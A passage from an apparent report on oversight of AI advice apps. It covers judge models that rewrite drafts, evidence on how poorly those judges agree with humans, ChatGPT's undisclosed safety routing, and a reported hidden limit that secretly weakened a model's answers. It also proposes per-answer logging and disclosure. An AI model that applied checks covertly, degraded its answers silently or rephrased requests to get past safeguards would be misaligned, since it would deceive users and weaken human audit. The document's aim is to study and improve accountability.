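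How much a false alarm matters depends on what follows it. If each flag sends a conversation to a human reviewer, the figures in the first column mean that reviewers must read 1,577 conversations to find the 92 that were flagged correctly. If a flag only adds guidance to a model's instructions, a mistake might lead to one unnecessary question. Areias and colleagues did not test this, because the psychologists rated escalation only in conversations they considered risky. In a system like PAIR-SAFE, a false alarm means rewriting an answer that had nothing wrong with it.

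The Ash audit also shows that a chat model's trained behaviour can catch risks that a separate check misses. Ash runs a live safety classifier alongside its chat model. Across 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 with suicide or self-harm content that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the chat model had offered crisis resources on its own. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm, and the classifier did not react when the code appeared later without explanation.

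### Rewriting until the judge approves

Some designs allow more than one revision. *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues, 2027), a workshop paper that appeared in November 2026, describes a loop that continues until the judge has no more objections. The paper is about discrimination and stereotypes, but the same loop could enforce rules about advice.

The first model answers the user's request. A second model, the judge, receives the answer and 15 written guidelines, such as a rule against evaluating people by sensitive attributes. If it finds a violation, it returns the verdict UNSAFE, the guideline concerned, the exact sentence or phrase at fault and a reason. A third model, the refiner, receives all of this along with the user's request and the earlier rejected versions. It rewrites the answer and sends it back to the judge, and the user sees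 nothing until the verdict is SAFE.

Parziale and colleagues report that every answer eventually complied with the guidelines, but this was almost guaranteed because the loop ended only when the judge classified the answer as compliant. No human rated the results, so it is unclear from the study whether the final answers were fairer, still useful, or merely phrased in a way that passed the judge's check.

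The experiment shows how much the outcome depends on which model is the judge. The researchers ran the same 262 deliberately difficult prompts through eight arrangements of GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the judges found between 221 and 1,763 violations, depending on the arrangement. In the clearest comparison, Claude wrote the answers, GPT refined them, and only the judge changed. Claude found 445 violations as the judge, and GPT found 1,763. A few answers that needed many rounds probably account for much of that total, because the typical answer still needed only two rounds while one needed 144. Both models are fairly old. But the guidelines were the same in every arrangement, so a deployer that published them would have told outsiders little about how strictly the system applied them.

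Parziale and colleagues withheld the user's question from the judge model so that it would assess the answer without being influenced by what led to it. The answer alone may be enough to check a rule against degrading language. But one of the 15 guidelines says that the output must comply with instructions, which the judge isn't given. Sensitive advice also often fails by leaving something out. If a user mentions having just stopped taking antidepressants, a judge without the question can't detect that the answer lacks a necessary warning about them.

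### How far can a judge's verdict be trusted?

Developers often defend judge models by pointing out that they agree with people most of the time. The largest test so far, by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, covered 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements. On a widely used set of paired chatbot answers, the better judges picked the same winner as a human expert about 85% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

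kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judges with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48.

Chance agreement can't explain a drop that large, because 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.70 if the two answers were equally likely to win. The 85% excludes pairs that people called a tie, and the kappa very likely includes them. If so, the judges' main weakness is recognising when two answers are about equally good.

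*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) provides similar evidence from a different subject, comparing how people and two recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, choose between research ideas. The models gave exactly the same verdict as people 64% and 65% of the time, and the opposite verdict in no more than 10% of cases. Most of the other disagreements involved ties. People agreed exactly with one another only 44% of the time, so the models don't account for all the disagreement. This suggests that when a judge must label every draft ALLOW or REVISE, its verdicts are least informative for borderline drafts.

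The two models agreed with each other 82% of the time, far more than either agreed with people. If a deployer adds a second model as a judge and it agrees with the first, that is weaker evidence than it might seem that the first was right.

Showing that a judge is consistent doesn't help much either. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% consistency when the same judge repeats a comparison and 76% agreement between different judges, so the choice of judge may matter more than random variation between runs. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) finds that a judge can give very stable scores that agree only weakly with people's scores. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated their verdicts but noticeably favoured an answer because of its position in the pair. A judge that scores one draft at a time can't have this position bias,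 but it can be just as consistently wrong about something else.

Agreement is no better on emotional support, the area closest to the advice discussed here. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests a system for personalised support, used three judge models to compare pairs of replies. Any two judges agreed in 66 to 76% of comparisons, or 82 to 91% excluding ties.

Judges also tend to favour their own text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, reviews this research and notes that later work traced the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, not only to which model family produced it. This preference might explain part of the gap between Claude and GPT as judges of Claude's answers. The paper also cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families tracked human ratings better than one large judge. A panel costs more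 per answer, and its members can still miss the same errors.

Newer judges do much better on questions with a correct answer. On a test that includes mathematics and coding, Norman and colleagues measured kappas from 0.27 for an older open model to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. But skill on one test was a poor guide to skill on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on the chatbot answers and twentieth on the test with correct answers. A deployer therefore has to test its judge on the kind of advice its system gives, using its own criteria, and compare the results with the judgments of people qualified to give that advice.

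### What does a judge add if it is only another model?

A judge model is also built by training and prompting. If those methods are too unreliable to govern the first model, it seems odd to rely on them for the second. A third model to check the judge would have the same weakness.

As an argument about error rates, this goes too far, because two unreliable checks can be better than one if they fail on different things. If the first model leaves out a necessary warning in one answer in 100, and the judge overlooks one such omission in ten, only one answer in 1,000 goes out without its warning. This holds only if the judge is no worse at noticing the first model's mistakes than at noticing mistakes in general. Two models that learned from similar text may well miss the same things, and a judge with the wrong criteria will not catch the omission. The best evidence that an extra layer can help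 comes from Sword Health, where psychologists saw a clear improvement. In the Ash audit, both layers failed in only three of the 80 conversations that the classifier had missed, but there the chat model made up for the check's failures.

It is harder to show that the second model causes the improvement. PAIR-SAFE's first model already had instructions to follow the principles of motivational interviewing, but the judge still sent back a third of its drafts. The generic judge was also a second model, yet it let almost every draft through, so the detailed scale seems to account for most of the improvement. Kim and colleagues did not compare their system with further training of the first model, so it is unclear whether a deployer could get the same improvement without a judge.

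The scale also helps with accountability because people can read it and dispute it. A psychiatrist who reads the criteria can see that warnings count as confrontation and object before anyone is harmed. Nobody can read a model's weights that way. People can also read the first model's system prompt, but it doesn't show how the model assessed a particular draft. The judge's criteria come with a result for each draft, so a reviewer can check how many of 500 drafts that failed for being too directive contained sound medical advice.

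The verdict on a single draft fills part of the gap that training and prompting leave. It records that the draft failed, on which measure, and, in the design by Parziale and colleagues, because of which sentence. An investigator doesn't have to rely on the judge's own account to know that these parts of the record had an effect, because the verdict stopped the draft and the feedback became part of the text from which the next draft was written.

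The judge's stated reasons deserve less trust. A model generates them the same way it generates any other text, and Rakshit and colleagues found that written reasoning can be a poor guide to the advice it accompanies. The stated reason for a low score may be that the draft lacked empathy, when the score actually reflected the draft's length or style. An investigator could test a reason by changing the sentence it mentions and rerunning the judge several times to see whether the verdict changes.

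In the antidepressant case, a saved verdict would show that the draft contained a warning, that the judge counted it as confrontation, and that its feedback was to remove advice. An auditor could then trace the omission to a criterion, and from there to the people at the deployer who decided to apply a counselling scale to questions about medication, without having to guess what a model learned in training.

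## What should users be told when an answer has been changed?

A saved verdict would help an auditor, but the user in the antidepressant case has no reason to ask for an audit, because nothing on the screen shows that the answer was changed. In September 2025, ChatGPT users worked out for themselves that some of their messages were going to a model they hadn't chosen, which led to a public argument about how much a company should reveal about such changes.

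### The ChatGPT routing case

OpenAI announced on 2 September that it would soon send some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model because, it said, reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently in tests and are harder to trick. The post did not explain how users would know that the model had been switched.

On 27 September, a user of the social network X reported that ChatGPT was rerouting messages to a model OpenAI had never documented. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, traces the discovery to technical data about each exchange, which listed the replying model as gpt-5-chat-safety.

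Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Turley wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system, which might switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Each switch was temporary and made message by message, and users could find out about it by asking.

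"Sensitive and emotional topics" covers much more than acute distress. The German technology site heise pointed out in *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch. Many of the complaints came from paying subscribers. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they could not turn the routing off, and that one called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that other critics found the system patronising and objected that it blurred the line between child safety and broader restrictions.

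Lex argued that the router reacted to almost any show of feeling, citing 48 exchanges in which the user called the model "Nexus". ChatGPT rerouted "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus." It also rerouted "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", but not "Distil that last reply for me".

These examples strongly suggest that acute distress wasn't the only thing that triggered the switch, but they don't establish what else did. OpenAI's router considers the context of the conversation, and the two requests to distil a reply presumably came at different points, so the friendlier wording may not be why they were handled differently. OpenAI was also trying to detect unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and a classifier could flag affectionate messages to a named persona as a sign of it. Lex's messages also went to GPT-5's automatic mode, where the router is supposed to choose the model,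 so people who had deliberately selected GPT-4o had a stronger complaint.

Turley confirmed the routing and the broad type of topic that triggered it. He also confirmed that users were told only if they asked. Users provided the name of the safety model and the examples of harmless messages, and they also reported another hidden model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, for requests that might be illegal.

Some users could still find out which model had answered, if they knew where to look. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes a label, added in August 2025, that named the model when the user hovered over the "Regenerate" button. In a post on OpenAI's own forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user reported seeing a message that GPT-5 had written the reply, while the menu still showed GPT-4o. Neither the label nor the message explained why that model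 had been used.

Within a week, OpenAI changed which model received sensitive messages. Its *Model Release Notes* for 3 October explain that the fast model, GPT-5 Instant, now handled distress as well as the reasoning model did, so these messages would go to GPT-5 Instant instead when people were using the automatic mode or a non-reasoning model. ChatGPT would still name the model only when asked. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), an OpenAI overview from the same month, describes the same routing but does not say what users can learn about it.

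In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI confirmed that it had rerouted sensitive conversations to "safer models". It estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that detecting such rare conversations means accepting some false positives. As with Sword Health's flags, false alarms could easily outnumber real cases. That would explain much of what users saw without any hidden policy against affection.

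OpenAI has since removed much of that system. It ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to the low-priced Go plan, according to a note of 11 December 2025 quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page current in December 2026, says that ChatGPT may switch models when someone reaches a usage limit, but does not mention switching for emotional messages. OpenAI may have stopped switching models for those messages, or the page may just not describe it.

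ChatGPT can also give a more cautious answer because of something the user wrote in a different chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations that raise a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and didn't explain in the announcement whether users can read them. In its tests, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes, which users can't correct if they don't know the notes exist.

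### Which changes does a user need to know about?

Rerouting is one of five kinds of change, which the antidepressant case can illustrate.

| Change | Example | What the user can tell from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another model answers | A more cautious model replies in place of the one the user chose | Very little, though the tone may shift |
| Softer wording | "Call your prescriber today" becomes "You might want to check in with your prescriber" | Nothing |
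| Added information | The number of a crisis line appears at the end | What the software added, but not why |
| Removed information | The warning about sudden withdrawal disappears | Nothing |
| Withheld answer | The app declines to discuss medication | That it declined, if it does so openly |

A reasonable test for whether to tell users about a change is whether they would act differently if they knew. By that test, removed information matters most. If the app took out a warning about stopping the tablets, the user couldn't tell from the answer they received, but would probably call the prescriber if they found out. Finding out that the app had taken out a compliment wouldn't change what they did.

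Softer wording is usually harmless, but it can change what a reader does. If "today" becomes "you might want to", someone who would have rung this afternoon may wait for their next appointment. Software that checks only for deleted facts would miss this change, because it removes the urgency but none of the facts.

Leaving a change unannounced is easiest to justify when it adds information, because the user can read the addition and ignore it. But they may want to know what judgement led to it. For example, someone who asks about tablets and gets a crisis number might want to know that the software has classed them as a suicide risk, particularly if it has saved a note saying so.

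Which model answers rarely affects a decision about medication. If a better model replaces the original and gives sound advice, the user can act on it without knowing which model it came from. But the switch does matter to users who have paid for a particular model or learned from experience how far to trust it.

Users need little further notice of an open refusal, since they can see that they have to look elsewhere. A disguised refusal is much worse. One example, though not from sensitive advice, is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a hidden restriction was disclosed in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that sets out its safety testing. If software detected a request for help with building advanced AI models, Fable would still answer, but less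 effectively, and the user would not be told. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, the methods included altering the prompt and adjusting the model itself, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anyone who got one of these answers would have taken it for the best the model could do. Researchers and developers protested, and Anthropic dropped the secrecy the day after the release.

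Telling the user is not always the best remedy, even for a change that matters. If the software can recognise that a rewrite has dropped a medical warning, it should restore the warning rather than notify the user that safety information was removed. Notices make more sense when the deployer leaves something out on purpose. For example, an app might never say how many tablets of a medicine are dangerous, because the person asking may be planning an overdose. A parent whose child has just swallowed some needs to know that the app is withholding this information, so that they call a poison centre instead of assuming the answer is complete.

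### Four forms of disclosure

The simplest form of disclosure is a general notice, such as a line on the sign-up page saying that software may revise answers before the user sees them. Users can read it before they rely on the service, but they can't learn from it whether a particular answer has been changed. OpenAI's post of 2 September was such a notice. Lex cites the post but still calls the router undisclosed, which is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because the company had announced that it would override the user's choice of model. But the post mentioned acute distress, so a person chatting happily to "Nexus" could not have known that it applied to them.

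A label on the message itself shows users which answer was changed. When Anthropic's software moves a request from Fable to a less capable model, Anthropic now shows a notice of the switch and labels the response with the name of the model that answered. The user can switch back afterwards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same arrangement for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The safeguards that trigger the switch respond to things like cybersecurity requests, not distress, but an advice app could use the same label.

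A label works well for routing, where the model's name is most of what there is to tell, but less well for rewriting. PAIR-SAFE's judge sent back about a third of all drafts, so a "revised" label would appear on about a third of replies. Only about one revision in five was worse than the draft, so a user who took the label as a warning would usually be wrong. A useful label has to describe the kind of change, for example "This answer leaves out dosage information", and appear only when the change could matter.

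ChatGPT disclosed its routing mainly to users who asked. This avoids cluttering the screen, but it only helps people who already suspect a change. Turley also promised only the name of the model, not the reason for the switch. If a user asks for the reason, the chatbot can easily invent one, so the explanation should come from the saved verdict. In the antidepressant case, it might read, "A check removed a warning about stopping your medication because it found the wording too directive." A user who read that would learn about both the warning and a fault in the app.

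Showing users the original draft is the fullest form of disclosure, because they can judge the change without relying on anyone's description of it. It also takes the most effort from users, who would have to compare two versions that often differ only in tone. Some drafts were rejected because they are dangerous, so a deployer could release drafts that failed on style and withhold those that failed on safety. This rule would work well in the antidepressant case, where the judge treated a medical warning as a fault of style, because the user could still read the warning.

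These forms work best together. Users see a general notice that answers are sometimes changed, a mark on each answer that lost something important, and the reason for the change one tap away. Access to drafts can then be limited to the few people who want to dispute a change.

### Arguments for and against telling users

Disclosure lets users make informed choices, but it may matter more in practice because it lets them complain. Users can't complain about a change they don't know about. The ChatGPT complaints began because someone inspected technical data, which few people in distress would think to do. The Fable complaints began with one paragraph in a very long document. Both sets of complaints were useful, because in each case the company explained or changed its system within days.

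Users can also spot errors that the deployer can't, because they usually know whether they are in distress, while a classifier has to infer it. If a mark came with a button to report a mistake, the deployer would learn about false alarms that it would otherwise count as successful interventions. Some people in danger will deny it, so the deployer would need to check the reports.

The argument from trust is that people mind a hidden change more than an announced one. The Fable case offers some support. Goldman notes that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, and the protest did not focus on the company's cybersecurity and biology restrictions, which it disclosed with a visible notification. But people who complain on social media are a poor sample of users, and some critics objected to the restriction itself, visible or not.

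One argument against disclosure is that a notice could distract or alarm someone in a crisis. In a sample conversation that OpenAI published in October 2025, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. Telling this person that a second, unseen program has just replaced the reply could feed that fear. This is a good reason to delay the notice or keep it in a menu, where the user or someone helping them can find it later, but it doesn't justify keeping the change secret permanently. Anything the person needs for their immediate safety should be in the answer itself, without delay.

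Only the fourth form risks showing the user a harmful draft. A mark can show, without repeating the number, that the app left out a lethal dose.

A company may also hide a safeguard to make it harder to defeat. Anthropic gave this reason for Fable's restriction in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). If people can see when a safeguard acts, they can rephrase a request until it stops, so a visible safeguard has to be robust. A hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version, but still concluded that secrecy had been "the wrong tradeoff". In sensitive advice, the argument applies to a small number of requests, such as those for methods of suicide, but not to a question about whether to stay off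 an antidepressant, because the person asking isn't trying to get around a safeguard.

The objection that nobody reads notices is strong against general notices and marks on every third reply, but much weaker against a mark that appears once in a few hundred answers and gives a specific fact, such as that the app has left out the dose. Users are more likely to read marks that are rare, which is another reason to reserve them for changes that could affect a decision.

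### What users say they want

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) studied people's views on the system prompt, a related kind of hidden influence. They first sorted 1,309 prompts, some published by companies and most collected from online communities, into seven topics, such as the AI's role, its communication style and safety. They then surveyed 109 English-speaking people, who read real instructions, weighed their benefits and risks, and looked at mock-ups of chat screens that disclosed the prompt at eight moments.

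Of the 109 participants, 68% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, 21% wanted it in certain situations and 11% did not want it. One participant wanted to see the prompt when the AI "gives advice that affects decisions, like legal, medical, or financial guidance", but others saw little need for it in routine use. Some wanted to see it when the AI had refused a harmless request. These answers come close to the test proposed above of whether knowing would change what the person does.

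Of the participants, 73% thought security risks were a valid argument against publishing prompts, and 57% thought the same of misuse. But more than half saw no reason to hide the prompt from them personally. Those who did mostly said that it would be too much information or impractical.

On average, participants chose between three and four of the eight moments for disclosure. The most popular were first use (60%), system updates (55%) and opening the settings (55%). A switch of model was also an option but was not in the top three, so the anger over ChatGPT's routing may not reflect what most people would ask for. Of the choices about format, 27% were for the complete prompt and 23% for a summary. Participants preferred a summary at the start of a new chat and the complete prompt in the settings. Neumann and colleagues recommend offering both, with a short guide on the screen and the details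 a few clicks away.

Most participants (79%) also wanted some influence over the prompts, although only 8% wanted to edit them freely. Disclosure alone would not have satisfied the ChatGPT subscribers either, because they wanted their chosen model back. Anthropic's users can switch back after a fallback, but the same safeguards may then switch them away again.

The survey has clear limits as a guide to rewritten answers. A system prompt applies to every conversation, and reading it wouldn't reveal whether or how a particular draft was changed, especially since models don't always follow their instructions. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI. Two-fifths used it at least daily, and only 12% didn't know that system prompts existed. Most importantly, it's easy to say yes to transparency in a survey. Neumann and colleagues measured what people said they preferred, not how they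 behaved, and they cite research showing that most users never change default settings.

The survey therefore can't show whether disclosure leads people to rely on good answers and question bad ones. More trust isn't necessarily better, because a reassuring label could lead people to trust an answer whose warning has been removed. A deployer could test this by taking users whose answers had information deliberately left out and showing a specific mark to a random half of them. It could then compare how many in each half opened the explanation and how many got the missing information from a pharmacist or doctor.

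## What should be recorded about each answer?

An app can tell a user that a check removed a warning only if it has kept the draft answer and the check's verdict. Someone investigating a complaint needs the same records, and would want to know what the user read, what the software had changed, which component changed it, under which rule, and who approved that rule. These questions largely determine what a deployer needs to record.

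### From questions to fields

To establish what the user read, the investigator needs the exact text of the delivered answer and the time it was sent. They also need everything the model received: the user's message, earlier messages, any notes saved from other chats, such as ChatGPT's safety summaries, and any documents the software looked up. The entry should keep the text of those documents as it was at the time, because a linked page may change. For example, if a bank's assistant quotes last month's mortgage rate, it may have correctly read an outdated page that the bank may have updated since.

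The entry for each answer should include the draft and every revision, so that investigators can see what changed. It should also identify the exact version of each model and each set of instructions, so that they can trace a change to the component that made it. If the software sent the message to a different model from the one the user chose, the entry should name both models and give the reason for the switch. It should also include the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is, because investigators need to use the same settings to replay the conversation.

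The rule behind a change is usually a criterion that the judge model applied, so the entry needs the version of the criteria, the judge's scores and reasons, and the pass marks. The pass marks are needed to interpret the scores, because the deployer may have changed them since the answer was given. A draft that scores 2.8 for partnership fails if the pass mark is 2.90 but passes if it is 2.50.

One approval may cover millions of answers, so each entry only needs a link to it.

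### A log entry for the antidepressant case

The entry below applies this to the invented support app. All its values are made up except the pass mark for partnership, which comes from PAIR-SAFE.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry | Answer 4 in conversation 48210 |
| Message received | 14 November 2026, 21:04:10 |
| User's message | "I stopped taking my antidepressant last week and I feel better. Should I just stay off it?" |
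| Other context | Six earlier messages in this conversation; no saved notes |
| Retrieved material | None; the medicines guide was available, but the model did not search it |
| Routing | User chose no model; risk score 0.12, below the 0.50 that triggers the crisis model; sent to the standard model |
| First model | Support model, version of 20 October 2026 |
| System prompt | Version 14, approval A-207 |
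| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, no fixed seed |
| Draft | "I'm glad you're feeling better. Stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause dizziness, anxiety and poor sleep, and low mood can come back weeks later. Call your prescriber today before you decide." |
| Judge model | Judge, version of 2 September 2026 |
| Criteria | Version 3, approval A-198 |
| Scores | Partnership 2 out of 5; confrontation 1 |
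| Pass marks | Partnership at least 2.90; confrontation 0 |
| Verdict and reason | REVISE: "Warns the client and tells them what to do" |
| Feedback | "Remove the advice and reflect the client's feelings" |
| Revision | "It sounds as though this week has been a relief, and you're wondering what it means. What matters most to you as you think about what comes next?" |
| Check of the revision | Did not run; the app does not check revisions |
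| Delivered answer | The revision, unchanged, at 21:04:19 |
| Notice to the user | None |

Suppose approval A-198 shows that the head of product approved the criteria on 3 September for conversations about habits and motivation, and a linked waiver postpones a psychiatrist's review of them until the end of the year. An investigator could then answer all five questions in a few minutes and would find two faults. The criteria treat a medical warning as confrontation, and the app applied them to a question about medication, which was outside the approved scope. The investigator could find the second fault only by following the link from the log entry to the approval.

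### What is lost if the deployer keeps less

Many deployers might want to keep only the text the user saw, or that text plus the few items needed to replay the conversation.

| Question | Delivered answer only | Delivered answer, conversation, system prompt and first model's version |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user read? | Answerable | Answerable |
| What had the user asked? | Unanswerable | Answerable |
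| What did the software change? | Unanswerable | Unanswerable |
| Which component made the change? | Unanswerable | Unanswerable, and replays could mislead |
| Under which rule? | Unanswerable | Unanswerable |
| Who approved the rule? | Unanswerable | Unanswerable |

An investigator who had only the delivered answer couldn't tell that the user had mentioned medication. The larger set of records is enough for an app with a single model, but in this app it could lead the investigator to blame the wrong component. If they replayed the message through the first model, the warning might appear in almost every answer, and they would probably conclude that the first model had made a rare mistake. The deployer might then add a stronger instruction about medical risks to the system prompt. The first model would write firmer warnings, and the judge would send back even more of them.

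### Recording the checks that did not run

The record should show when a check did not run. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the check passed the answer or was switched off.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR on a test of seven chatbots before the midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three.

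Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers had done part of the test through the API, the interface that developers use to build Claude into their own software. The nonprofit that commissioned the test said it had checked answers from the API against answers from the website and found them comparable. That is a reasonable reply about the overall error rate, but it doesn't show which safeguards were active when Claude gave a particular wrong answer. Anthropic had also recently changed Claude's default instructions on the website to improve its responses to requests for voting advice, so the date of an answer could matter as well as the interface.

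Web search is one safeguard that works most of the time. In Anthropic's tests, which used more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. In the NPR story, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. It may have answered from memory, or searched and found an outdated page. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, though the first problem calls for more consistent searching and the second for better sources.

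Like the election researchers, a deployer who builds an advice app on a provider's API can't assume that the app gets every protection in the provider's own product. For each safeguard, the app's log should show whether the check ran and found nothing, ran and acted, or did not run. If it did not run, the log should also give the reason, such as a setting or a timeout. If the provider runs a check but doesn't report the result, the deployer should record the result as unknown.

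### Linking answers to approvals

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail designed mainly to establish which version of a system was running and who authorised it. The trail has three layers and covers a model's whole life, from choosing training data to handling incidents.

The capture layer consists of small pieces of code, called emitters, which the developer attaches to tools already in use. One might record that a training run has finished, another that someone has changed a prompt template, and a third that a guardrail has blocked something. People add their own decisions in the same format, as one of three types of event:

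- An approval authorises something, such as using a dataset or releasing a model to more customers.
- A risk waiver allows a departure from the normal controls, for a limited time or under stated conditions.
- An attestation is a statement that something is true, for example that the required tests are complete.

Each of these events includes the name of the person responsible, their reasons, what the decision applies to, any limits on it, and references to supporting documents. This is the most useful part of the proposal for the antidepressant case, because under most current arrangements the decision to postpone the psychiatrist's review might be recorded only in an email. If it is recorded as a waiver in the trail, it has an owner and an expiry date, and an auditor can search for every answer the app gave while the waiver was in force.

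The store layer links each event to the one before it, which makes tampering detectable. The use layer lets an auditor verify the record, filter it, compare two versions of a system and export the relevant part. If a provider does not want to share its internal logs with a deployer, it can publish a signed reference to an event along with a few harmless details, such as the model's version.

All events share a short set of core fields:

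- an event identifier, the time, the system, the actor and the type of event
- identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment
- a field for any further details
- two codes that link the event to the previous one, and an optional signature

Particular sectors can add their own rules. For example, a rule for high-risk systems could require the audit trail to show an approval before any release.

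Ojewale and colleagues use their mortgage scenario to show how this would help. A loan officer escalates the complaint months after the bank launched BankGPT. Investigators filter the trail for events involving the assistant around the date of the complaint. They find out which training data and test results the bank had when it signed off the model. They also learn when the bank opened the assistant to this group of customers, and which prompt template, sampling settings and product catalogues were in use. The approvals and waivers show who authorised each step and on what conditions.

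The investigators still don't know why the assistant recommended that mortgage. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the bank would have to analyse other logs and interview staff to find out. Part of the reason is that their design keeps little of the conversation, favouring hashes over full text to protect privacy. A hash is a short code computed from a text. The same text always produces the same code, but nobody can turn the code back into the text. The bank could therefore use the hash to confirm that an exact copy of the advice saved by the customer was genuine, but without a copy it couldn't use the hash to find out what the advice was. The design does allow an event to point to a fuller log with stricter access, and an entry like the one for the antidepressant case would belong there.

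The researchers also built a small open-source version in Python. It can record training runs, live requests and human decisions in one file, and check whether anyone has altered the file. This shows that the parts work together. The researchers say it takes little effort to add to existing software, but they did not test it in a real investigation. Their account of the mortgage complaint only illustrates how an investigation might go. They call for studies of how auditors and regulators use audit trails, and of whether keeping them changes how developers behave.

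### Existing and planned standards

A deployer can take some of its record fields from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, including one for calls to AI models. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the model an application requested and the model that replied, along with the sampling settings and the length of the input and output. The project's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* adds an evaluation record well suited to a judge's verdict, with a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation.

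The table compares this format with the audit trail.

| Part of the log entry | OpenTelemetry | Ojewale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, system prompt and output | Fields exist, but are off by default | Mostly hashes and references |
| Model requested and model that replied | Separate fields | Identifiers for the model and deployment |
| Sampling settings | Fields for each call | Recorded when someone changes them |
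| Judge's score and reason | Evaluation record | No dedicated event; a triggered guardrail is closest |
| Pass mark | No field | No dedicated field |
| Which text the user read | No field | No field |
| Approvals and waivers | No field | Dedicated events |

Most of the gaps in OpenTelemetry's format arise because it treats each call to a model as a separate operation. The antidepressant case involved three calls, one each for the draft, the verdict and the revision. With text recording switched on, the draft and the revision would both appear as outputs, and the deployer would have to add a marker showing which one reached the user. Similarly, if the app's own router overrides the user's choice of model before the call, the field for the requested model will contain the router's choice, so the user's choice needs its own field.

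OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* also lists a field for the documents a system retrieved, but it recommends only an identifier and a relevance score for each. The identifier shows which page an assistant used, but not what was on it at the time.

By default, OpenTelemetry's format leaves out instructions, messages and answers, because they are sensitive and often large. For live services where this is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the log. This is sensible for sensitive advice too. But a deployer that never changes the default will record the length of each answer without its text.

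The format is also unfinished. Wang (2026) writes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved it to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released it as of 21 August.

Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, are writing a broader standard for AI logs. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. National members voted on an early draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. In June, Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the standard had reached the final draft stage. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the European edition, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives a publication date of June 2027.

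A European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), builds on the international one and is meant to support the EU's AI Act. It groups the events to log by whether they help to analyse hazardous situations, indicate that a system has changed substantially, or help the provider or deployer monitor it in use. It also sets requirements for deciding which events to log and for continually reviewing that decision. The removal of a medical warning would presumably belong in the first group, but only if someone had foreseen that a check on tone could remove one. The draft was open for comment in May and could still change, so a deployer that starts logging now has to choose many of its own fields.

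### How much space would the log take?

OpenTelemetry gives high storage costs as one reason not to record text by default. A rough estimate suggests that cost is a weak objection for text alone. Suppose an advice service gives a million answers a day and an English word takes six bytes, including the space after it.

| Part of the entry | Average size per answer |
|---|---|
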